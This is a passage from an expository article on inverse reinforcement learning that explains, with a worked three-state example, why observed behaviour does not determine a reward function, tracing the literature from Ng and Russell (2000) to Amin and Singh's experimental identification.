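# Why behaviour does not fix a reward function: unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning from Ng and Russell to the planner-reward ambiguity

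## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a driver, a mouse in a maze or a shopper on a website. The observer knows how the surroundings respond to each action and looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, under which the observed behaviour makes sense. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing the central difficulty, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined.

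In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a ready formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive but doubt that they could state the exact weights to give speed, following distance, lane changes and the other factors in good driving. Demonstrating such a task is much easier, and IRL starts from the demonstration. Economists have long worked on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, with "utility" in place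 of "reward". Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard model in that field and a popular model in IRL predict identical behaviour.

### The Markov decision process

Like reinforcement learning, IRL models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and a reward function R. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call everything except the reward the *environment*. The term is convenient because in IRL the observer knows the environment but not the reward.

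A small example has three states, A, B and C. In A the agent can stay or move to B, in B it can stay or move to C, and in C it stays for ever. Each action has only one possible outcome, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is R = (0, 0.3, 1) for each step spent in A, B and C respectively. The agent always moves when it can.

"Always move" is a *policy*, a rule π that says which action the agent takes in each state. (Policies may also randomise, giving each action a probability.) The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and the *value* of a state under a policy, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Values obey a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

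V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the policy. In the example, we can work backwards from C. The agent collects 1 per step there for ever, so V(C) = 1 + 0.9 V(C), which gives V(C) = 10. From B it collects 0.3 and moves to C, so V(B) = 0.3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3. From A it collects nothing and moves to B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 9.3 = 8.37.

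For larger problems it helps to solve all the equations at once. Write P_π for the matrix whose rows hold the transition probabilities under the policy. Then V = R + γP_πV, and hence V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. For the agent that always moves, the inverse matrix is

| Start | Discounted time in A | in B | in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

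Each entry is the discounted number of steps the agent will spend in a state. An agent starting in A spends one step there, one step in B that counts for 0.9, and all later steps in C, which together count for 8.1. Multiplying the first row by the rewards gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 8.1 × 1 = 8.37 again. The matrix depends only on the environment and the policy, so an observer who knows both can compute it without knowing the reward, and much of the theory relies on this.

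The *value of an action*, usually written Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Staying in B for one step and then moving on is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 9.3 = 8.67, against 9.3 for moving at once. Staying in A for one step is worth 0.9 × 8.37 = 7.533, against 8.37 for moving at once. Moving has the higher value in both states. A policy is *optimal* when no action in any state has a higher value than the one the policy picks. Checking one action at a time is enough because of a result behind policy iteration, which Rawat and Rust describe. If we compute a policy's values, switch to the best action in each state and find that nothing changes, those values are the highest attainable. So the agent in the example is acting optimally for its reward.

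*Regret* is the return, under the true reward, that an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. Suppose the agent starts in A. If it moves to B and stays there, it collects 0.3 per step from the second step on, for a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and a regret of 8.37 − 2.7 = 5.67. If it never leaves A, its return is 0 and its regret is 8.37, whatever the policy prescribes in B, because the agent never gets there. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can likewise earn the highest possible return from its starting state and still prescribe bad actions in states the agent never reaches.

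Authors differ over what the reward may depend on. Ng and Russell, like Amin and Singh, make it depend on the state alone, as in the example. Others let it depend on the state, the action and the next state. Within one environment, including the next state adds nothing, since averaging over next states gives a simpler reward with the same values. But the average depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another, as Skalse and Abate point out. Amin and Singh also give the reward on arrival in a state rather than for the step spent there, which changes the values but never changes which action is best.

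### The inverse problem and its assumptions

In the basic IRL problem, the observer knows the environment and a policy that is optimal in it for some unknown reward, and must infer that reward. In the example, the observer knows the three states, the available moves and the discount factor of 0.9, sees that the agent always moves, and has to recover the reward (0, 0.3, 1). This set-up rests on three assumptions.

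The observer knows the environment. Someone who wrongly believed that moving from B leads back to A would have to conclude from the same behaviour that the agent values A and B equally, since an agent that preferred one would stay there. In fact, B is worth 0.3 a step and A is worth nothing.

The observer also sees the whole policy, which gives the action the agent would take in every state, including states it never reaches. Amin and Singh call this the policy observation setting and contrast it with the more realistic trajectory observation setting, in which the observer sees only sequences of states and actions. An observer who sees only a run that begins in B does not learn what the agent would do in A. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards may therefore both fit the demonstrations yet lead to different actions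 in states the demonstrations never visit.

The last assumption, that the agent is optimal, is the one real people most obviously violate. They make mistakes, and they act with limited information and limited ability to calculate. They also choose differently on different occasions in what looks like the same situation, whereas an optimal agent generally has a single best action in each state. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually explain this variation by supposing that the agent sees something the observer does not. Many IRL methods suppose instead that the agent gets some benefit from randomising, or that it errs at random and makes serious errors less often. Kang shows that the economists' hidden influences and the benefit from randomising can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour could distinguish them. All these approaches still assume in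 advance how the agent turns its reward into actions. An observer who must learn that too faces a considerably worse problem.

The first two assumptions are generous to the observer. That is their use: whatever ambiguity remains under them cannot be blamed on poor data.

### Identifiability and sample size

An observer may fail to find the reward because there are too few observations, or because no number of observations of the kind available could determine it. *Identifiability* concerns the second problem. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, apart from differences treated as irrelevant, such as the choice of units.

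Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a convenient formulation of the idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f be the function that takes a reward to the data it would generate, for instance an optimal policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish the two rewards. The function f sorts all possible rewards into groups, and even an ideal learner can only find the right group. Whether this is enough depends on what the reward is for. Let g be the function that takes a reward to the output needed, such as a policy for some new task. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g.

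The three-state example shows that the reward can remain ambiguous however much data the observer has. A single run from A reveals both of the agent's choices, from A to B and from B to C, and because the policy never varies, further runs add nothing. Yet the reward (0, 0, 1) would also make it best to move in both states, as would infinitely many others. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent cares about B.

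The statistical problem is real too, but it has its own literature. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) separates work on how many samples IRL needs from work on what the samples could reveal in principle. One strand of the former has absorbed the lesson of the latter by changing the target. Instead of estimating *the* reward, it estimates the consistent set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal (many papers say "feasible set"). *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a lower limit on the number of samples this takes in tasks of fixed length, when the observer can sample the outcome of any action in any state. The limit is of the order

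(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where H is the length of the task, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the accuracy wanted and δ the tolerated chance of failure. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the samples. The same paper gives a simple sampling strategy that matches the limit up to logarithmic factors. But what becomes more accurate here is the boundary of the set. If many rewards lie inside it, they are all still there when the sampling ends.

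### Why recover the reward at all

Someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can use *behaviour cloning*, which treats demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and fits a policy to them without using rewards. In their experiments, Abbeel and Ng compared against a crude version that repeats the expert's action in any state that appears in the demonstrations and picks an action at random elsewhere.

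Abbeel and Ng's own method uses IRL as a step but does not need it to recover the right reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If the features in the example are "being in A", "being in B" and "being in C", the totals for an agent starting in A are the row (1, 0.9, 8.1) from the matrix above. Any policy with the same totals earns the same return as the demonstrator under every choice of weights. The algorithm searches for a policy whose totals come within ε of the expert's. If the weights are suitably bounded, that policy's return is also within ε of the expert's under the true reward, whatever that is. Abbeel and Ng say that the method may never recover the expert's reward. They also show that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for k features. With three features,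 γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this worst-case guarantee requires about 11,500 runs, although a single run shows everything in this example.

So the ambiguity does no harm when the goal is imitation in a fixed environment. Skalse and Abate similarly say that an inferred reward must match the demonstrator's real intentions if it is meant to reveal them, but not if it is meant to help a machine imitate. Any reason for wanting the reward itself must therefore be something other than imitation in a fixed environment.

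The most common reason to infer an agent's reward, rather than copy its behaviour, is that the environment may change. Abbeel and Ng observe that blindly repeating an expert's trajectory would fail on a motorway, because the pattern of traffic is different each time. They call the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, and the hope that rewards will transfer to new environments has driven the field since. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still aims to predict what an expert would do in circumstances nobody has observed. Economists likewise want to predict how people would respond to new policies. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of how buyers would respond to a cut. Rawat and Rust describe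 how Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

A second reason to infer a reward is to do better than the demonstrator. Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, describes the long-run goal as machines that perform tasks beyond the abilities of human experts. An inferred reward gives an algorithm a standard for improving on the expert's behaviour, which a copied policy does not. But this goal is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, because improving on someone requires a view about which of their actions were errors. Suppose an agent with the true reward (0, 0.3, 1) stays in B by mistake and gets a return of 3 from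 there instead of 9.3. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal must conclude that B is at least as good as C, and will then help it to stay in B.

Sometimes the reward itself is the object of interest. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist studying a mouse's motives, and Kang mentions a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when they choose treatments. Copying the physicians' choices perfectly would not answer the economist's question.

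These uses depend on the reward being right, or at least on its errors not mattering. Suppose the door between B and C closes, so the agent in the example can go no further than B. It should still go there, for a return of 2.7 from A. But under the reward (0, 0, 1), which fits its earlier behaviour just as well, A and B both have value 0, so a machine planning with that reward could stay in A and lose the full 2.7. A copy of the old policy would move to B and lose nothing.

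## Ng and Russell, 2000: all the rewards that fit one policy

The true reward (0, 0.3, 1) and the alternative (0, 0, 1) both explain why the agent in the example always moves. So do many other rewards, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test for whether a given reward does.

Engineers had already solved a related problem in optimal control, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest cost. The inverse problem starts from a steering rule and looks for the cost that the rule minimises. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces it to Kalman, who in 1964 found a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear rule to be optimal for a linear system with a quadratic cost. For an MDP with finitely many states, the answer to Russell's 1998 question is a list of linear inequalities.

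### The theorem

Take an observed policy π and a candidate reward R that depends on the state alone. The policy is optimal for R when no action in any state has a higher value than the policy's own choice. Written out, that condition is

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and every action a. The term R(s) stands on both sides and cancels, and since γ is positive we can divide by it. What remains is a comparison between the average value of the next state under the policy's action and under the alternative. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for taking action a in every state. Then the whole collection of comparisons for that action is (P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0, where the inequality must hold in every row. The values themselves depend on the reward through V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and substituting this gives the theorem. The policy π is optimal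 for R if and only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The "only if" comes from reading the steps in order and the "if" from reading them in reverse.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state under the policy's action minus its expected value under action a. Amin and Singh, who count the reward on arrival in a state, reach the same inequality. In their version, P_a(I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of action values for a.

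In the three-state example, the only alternative to moving is to stay, and staying leads from each state back to itself. Each row of the comparison is therefore the row of the inverse matrix for the next state minus the row for the current one. For A this is (0, 1, 9) − (1, 0.9, 8.1) = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and for B it is (0, 0, 10) − (0, 1, 9) = (0, −1, 1). In C there is nothing to choose. For a reward (a, b, c) the theorem thus reduces to two conditions:

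b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c.

An agent that leaves B gets c per step for ever instead of b. An agent that leaves A gives up a per step and gets b for one step, then c for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the step in B carries a tenth of the total weight.

The true reward satisfies the conditions, since 0.3 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ 0.93. So does (0.5, 0, 1), since 0 ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ 0.9. But the true reward ranks B above A, and the second reward reverses that order. An agent with the second reward still leaves A and passes through B, where it gets no reward, because C gives more reward than A and is only one step beyond B.

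We can measure how much the agent's behaviour reveals. Suppose each of the three rewards may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the candidate reward functions fill a cube. The two conditions leave 31.7% of the cube. Every remaining candidate gives C the highest reward, or ties it for highest. That requirement alone would leave a third of the cube, so almost everything the observer learns is that C is best. The conditions also exclude cases such as (0.95, 0, 1), where A is so nearly as good as C that crossing B would not be worthwhile. The observer learns almost nothing about whether A or B is better, since 47% of the remaining candidates rank A higher and 53% rank B higher.

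An observer who sees only a run that begins in B learns less. For this case, Amin and Singh define the set as every reward under which at least one policy that agrees with the run is optimal. Here the only remaining constraint is b ≤ c, which half of the cube satisfies.

### The cone and the zero reward

If a reward satisfies the inequalities, then so does any positive multiple of it, and if two rewards satisfy them, then so does their sum. A set with these properties is a convex cone. In the example the cone is a wedge between two planes, b = c and a = 0.1b + 0.9c, which meet along the line of constant rewards. (Amin and Singh also put upper and lower limits on the rewards, which cut the cone down to a polytope, a solid with flat faces.)

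The zero reward is in the cone for every environment and policy, because multiplying zero by any matrix gives zero. Under this or any other constant reward, an agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with zero reward may by chance act exactly as an agent with real preferences would, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to call some purposeful agents indifferent.

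A natural fix is to require that the observed policy be the *only* optimal one, which replaces ≥ with > in the theorem. Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, explains that this achieves little because it removes the zero reward but leaves rewards arbitrarily close to it. In the example, (0, 0, 0.001) passes the strict test, and so do (0, 0.3, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1).

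Sometimes only a trivial reward satisfies the inequalities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, describe an agent in a 48 × 48 grid that chases a reward that moves to a random square each time it is collected. The agent moves in conflicting directions from the same squares, so no single nontrivial reward makes all its moves optimal, and solving the original problem is likely to return zero. Zhu and colleagues instead split the run at the moments when the goal changed, which they assume the observer knows, and estimate a separate reward for each stretch. A zero result can therefore indicate that the agent was not perfectly pursuing one fixed reward.

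### A linear programme that picks one reward

Having described the set, Ng and Russell proposed a way to choose from it. They preferred rewards under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives, and among those they preferred small and simple ones. In the notation of the theorem, their method maximises

Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

where the minimum runs over the actions the policy does not take. The theorem's inequalities act as constraints, together with a limit R_max on the size of each reward. The first sum is the margin over the next-best action, added up over the states. The second is a penalty on total size, which tends to set rewards to exactly zero in most states, and λ controls its strength. Without R_max the margin could grow for ever, since doubling a reward doubles its margin. This is a linear programme, a problem of maximising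 a linear expression under linear constraints (the minimum and the absolute values need only some extra variables), and standard software can solve it exactly.

In the example, the margin is (0.1b + 0.9c − a) + (c − b), which simplifies to −a − 0.9b + 1.9c. With R_max = 1, the solution depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty λ | Reward selected | Shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Best course from A if the door from B to C closes |
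|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | A and B equally good |
| 0.9 to 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 1) | go to B |
| 1 to 1.9 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | A and B equally good |
| above 1.9 | (0, 0, 0) | constant | anything |

No setting of λ returns the true reward (0, 0.3, 1), because under the criterion any reward for a halfway stage counts against a solution. Raising b by 1 adds 0.1 to the margin in A but takes 1 from the margin in B. At exactly λ = 0.9, many solutions are equally good. One is a shifted and rescaled copy of the true reward, but nothing distinguishes it from the others. The penalty is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every reward changes their total size without changing any decision. This is why the selected reward becomes more useful for λ between 0.9 and 1 and then less useful again.

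The result in the last row of the table holds in general. According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell claim that the solution is zero above a critical λ and stays well away from zero below it, and that the value to use is just below the critical one. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a threshold above which zero is optimal. In the example it gives 1.9, the largest coefficient in the margin. Setting λ just below 1.9 gives (0, 0, 1), the reward with which a machine could lose the full 2.7 when the door closes. Zhu and colleagues tell users to enter "their favorite positive number" for R_max, since it affects only the scale.

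The optimisation works as intended, but the two criteria it uses to select a reward come from the designer. Nothing in the agent's behaviour supports a wide margin over a narrow one, because the agent would have acted the same way in either case.

### The experiments

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by Shaz-5, describes the three small tasks on which Ng and Russell tested their methods. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, where it stops. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The Gradient reproduces figures from the original paper in which a single square carries a reward and the estimate becomes simpler as λ rises. Shaz-5's version recovered a reward close to the true one. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the penalty favours few non-zero rewards and this grid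 has only one. A grid with a modest reward halfway across would have been a harder test, for the same reason that (0, 0.3, 1) is hard in the three-state example.

The second task is the mountain car, in which a car must reach the top of a hill and the true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. The state consists of position and velocity, both continuous, so the theorem now imposes infinitely many conditions. According to Vaidyanath, the paper writes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions, which keeps the problem linear, and checks the conditions only at a large sample of states. Because a sum of this form may not be able to satisfy every condition, the method permits violations but counts them double. For the car, the functions were 26 bell-shaped curves over position, and Shaz-5 reports that the recovered reward captures the structure of the true one. Here too the set-up supplied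 part of the answer, because a reward built from functions of position alone cannot depend on speed.

In the third task the observer has only sample runs. It starts with the expert's runs and one random policy, and chooses weights that make the expert's return exceed the other policy's by as much as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of rivals and repeats. This requires a simulator and a way of finding a good policy for any given reward, but not a formula for the transition probabilities. The test was a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with noisy steps of length 0.2 and a reward of 1 in one corner region. Shaz-5 describes the solutions only as reasonable.

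Zhu and colleagues give firmer figures for a larger grid, 16 × 16 with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. With λ = 2 and R_max = 100, the programme took 1.65 seconds. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of states. The constraints guarantee that the true policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are presumably ties. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional. That figure is hard to interpret, because in the three-state example (0.5, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0.86 with the true reward even though it ranks A and B the wrong way round, and (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0.96. A recovered reward can be very similar to the true one in the environment where the observer watched the agent and still lead to bad decisions in the next environment.

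### Other rules for selecting, 2004 to 2008

Amin and Singh describe much of the later work as a search for heuristics that prefer some rewards to others as explanations. Abbeel and Ng kept the idea of a margin in 2004. In each round, one version of their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest gap. Ramachandran and Amir took a Bayesian approach in 2007. They start from a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before any observation, and update it on the expert's actions. The resulting probability distribution shows the uncertainty that a single answer would leave out. But if the agent never errs, all rewards strictly inside the cone predict the observed actions with certainty, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. With a uniform prior over the cube, the average reward after the update is (0.36,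 0.38, 0.75). A and B are nearly equal in that average because of the shape of the cube, not because of the agent's tastes. Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum-entropy method in 2008. It chooses the most random distribution over behaviour that still matches the demonstrator's feature totals, which in a deterministic environment makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the agent does make mistakes in the assumed pattern, they provide real information about the reward, because the frequency of each mistake then depends on how much reward it loses. However, the pattern is still an assumption about the agent, not something inferred from its behaviour.

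Anyone who uses one of these rules to predict behaviour in a new environment is assuming that the agent is likely to have a certain kind of reward, and should judge the rule by how plausible that assumption is.

### Potential shaping

So far the reward has depended on the state alone. When it may also depend on the next state, there is a further ambiguity, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They were studying the small bonuses that programmers often add to help a learning algorithm, and wanted to know which ones leave the best behaviour unchanged.

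Give every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first extra term adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero as T grows, because γ is less than 1 and Φ takes finitely many values. So the extra terms change the return from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every action value in state s falls by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The argument does not use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

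A shaped reward can look odd without changing which action is better. Suppose B has a potential of 5 in the example and the other states have 0. Moving from A to B now earns 4.5, staying in B for a step earns −0.2, moving from B to C earns −4.7, and C still earns 1 per step. The value of moving on from B is −4.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.3, and the value of waiting one step first is −0.2 + 0.9 × 4.3 = 3.67. The gap of 0.63 is the same as under the original reward, although someone reading only the list of rewards might conclude that the agent loves entering B and hates leaving it.

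Such shaping is only possible if the reward can depend on the transition. In the example, staying in B and leaving B must earn different amounts in the same state, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent. For the added term to depend only on s, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would have to be the same for every next state s′. If any state may follow any other, all the potentials must then be equal, and the term is the constant −(1 − γ)Φ, which shifts every reward by the same amount. Ng and Russell (2000) used state rewards, which thus exclude all shaping except such shifts. The difference between (0, 0.3, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) has another source, and changing the environment can reveal it, as closing the door does. An observer who allows rewards on transitions faces both that ambiguity and the one due to shaping, which no change to the transition probabilities will reveal.

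### Estimating the whole set

If every selection rule adds something the behaviour does not contain, an alternative is to select nothing and estimate the whole consistent set, as Metelli and others have done since 2021. The set has a convenient description when the reward may depend on state and action. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any shortfall ζ(s, a) that is zero for the action the agent takes and at least zero for the others. Then

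R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

is a reward for which the observed policy is optimal. The equation makes V the value of following the policy, and an alternative action a is worth V(s) − ζ(s, a), which is never more. In the other direction, every consistent reward has this form, with V as its value function and ζ as the amount by which each alternative falls short. The first two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over next states. In the three-state example there are five pairs of state and action, and the formula has five adjustable numbers, three values and two shortfalls. Watching the agent has fixed none of them and has only settled that the two shortfalls are not negative. If we then insist that staying and moving earn the same in each state, the shortfalls become γ times the two margins of the theorem, and b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c return.

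An observer who has only samples must first estimate the transition probabilities and the policy, and errors in these estimates distort the set of rewards that fit. Suppose moving from B always succeeds, but the observer's sample suggests that one attempt in ten leaves the agent in B. The condition b ≤ c is unaffected, but the other becomes a ≤ 0.11b + 0.89c instead of a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c. More samples would correct this error, but they would not settle whether the reward is (0, 0.3, 1) or (0.5, 0, 1), because both are well inside the set under either condition.

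The set of consistent rewards can still guide a decision. With the door between B and C closed, a machine in A must choose between staying there and going to B. The better choice depends on whether a or b is larger, and the consistent rewards are almost evenly divided on this. A machine with a single selected reward would lack this information, while one with the whole set can also compare worst cases, again with each reward between 0 and 1. The largest regret from going to B is 8.1, when the true reward is (0.9, 0, 1). The largest regret from staying in A is 9, when the true reward is (0, 1, 1). A cautious machine would go to B, where the worst-case regret is 0.9 lower, unless it could first watch the agent somewhere else.

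## Amin and Singh, 2016: which ambiguity experiments can remove

In 2016, Amin and Singh proposed observing the agent in other environments. Earlier researchers had sometimes pooled data from several environments, but they did not choose those environments and wanted only to predict or copy behaviour. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, as a psychologist can rebuild a maze between runs, and asked how much of the ambiguity this would remove. They first had to determine which kinds of ambiguity matter.

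### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Amin and Singh give three reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes what the agent does. And the same policy may be optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. For example, "always move" is optimal under both (0, 0.3, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1). They call the ambiguity from constant rewards, shifting and rescaling *representational unidentifiability*, and the ambiguity from observing the agent in too few environments *experimental unidentifiability*. They claim that experiments can remove all of the experimental ambiguity but none of the representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial.

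For this claim, two rewards are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. No experiment could distinguish the behaviour of two agents with equivalent rewards.

Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number preserves this equivalence. If the reward in every state rises by c, every policy's return rises by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, which also preserves the ranking. The inequalities in Ng and Russell's theorem give the same result. (I − γP_π)⁻¹ turns a constant reward into a constant list of values, and P_π − P_a turns any constant list into zeros because the rows of both matrices sum to 1.

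We can therefore represent each family of equivalent rewards by one standard member, its *canonical form*. We get it by subtracting the smallest entry from every entry of a reward and dividing by the range, so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. For example, the canonical form of (1, 2, 3, 4) is (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant reward has a range of zero, so we define its canonical form to be zero in every state.

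Conversely, Amin and Singh prove that two rewards with different canonical forms produce different behaviour in some environment, and they show how to construct one. If the rewards have different worst or best states, a choice between two states is enough. An agent with rewards (0, 0.3, 1) for states A, B and C that can go to either A or B at every step always goes to B, while one with (0.5, 0, 1) always goes to A. If the worst and best states are the same and the rewards differ only in between, the experimenter offers a gamble. An even chance of A or C is better than B for certain under (0, 0.3, 1), but worse under (0, 0.6, 1).

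The definition compares whole sets of optimal policies, but an observer sees only one policy from the set. An agent with the reward (0, 0, 1) is indifferent between A and B, so it might choose B, as an agent with (0, 0.3, 1) must. The observer can again distinguish the two by offering a choice between B for certain and a gamble with a 15% chance of C and an 85% chance of A. The agent with (0, 0.3, 1) takes B, and the agent with (0, 0, 1) takes the gamble.

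Constant rewards need separate treatment. The zero reward fits any behaviour, so no number of experiments can rule it out. But it is not equivalent to (0, 0.3, 1), because an indifferent agent has many more optimal policies than one that wants to reach C. Amin and Singh therefore say that an algorithm *succeeds at identification* if it returns a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true one is not constant. If the true reward is constant, any answer is acceptable. This exception is defensible because an indifferent agent may happen to act like one with the reward (0, 0.3, 1), and the algorithm must then give the same answer for both. Returning (0, 0.3, 1) does the indifferent agent no harm, since every policy is equally good for it, but returning zero could lead to a much worse policy for the other agent.

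They also define an approximate version, in which every entry of the estimated canonical form must lie within ε of the true one.

Representational ambiguity is superficial for some uses of a reward function but not for others. The canonical form of (0, 0, 0.001) is (0, 0, 1), so it does not show whether the agent cares about C slightly or intensely. We don't need that information to predict the agent or act on its behalf alone, but we do need it to weigh the agent's interests against another agent's.

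### Rewards that depend on transitions

The family of equivalent rewards is this small only because the reward depends on the state alone. If the reward may also depend on the action and the next state, potential shaping enlarges the family, because at a fixed discount factor no change to the dynamics will reveal it. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can make the agent act suboptimally in some environment. So for rewards on transitions, experiments that vary the dynamics can at best determine the reward up to positive rescaling and shaping.

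Amin and Singh also let the discount factor vary, so shaped rewards would not be equivalent under their definition. In the earlier example where B has a potential of 5, staying there earns −0.2 and leaving for C earns −4.7. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with this shaped reward behaves like one with the original reward, (0, 0.3, 1). At 0.5, the two agents behave differently. The agent with the original reward still leaves B, for a return of 1.3 instead of 0.6. The agent with the shaped reward stays, because staying forever gives −0.4 and leaving gives −3.7. This helps little in practice, since the discount factor describes the agent's patience, which an experimenter can rarely change.

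Rewards on transitions also make it riskier to rely on a single environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities change, the old data may put no limit on the expected reward in the new environment. Suppose the door between B and C starts to stick, so that one attempt in ten leaves the agent in B. The agent has never tried to leave B and failed, so its past behaviour is consistent with a reward of −1,000 for failing.

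### When the experimenter can choose any dynamics

When rewards depend only on the state, an experimenter who can set every transition probability can find the reward function's canonical form to any accuracy. Amin and Singh give a two-stage algorithm for this that needs only two actions.

The first stage finds the best and worst states by knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs the states and gives the agent two actions in each state, one that stays there and one that moves to the other state in the pair. An agent that prefers B to A will stay in B and leave A, whatever its discount factor. With d states, one experiment can compare d/2 pairs at once, and the losers drop out. After about log₂ d experiments, only the best state remains. A second tournament, in which the winners drop out, finds the worst.

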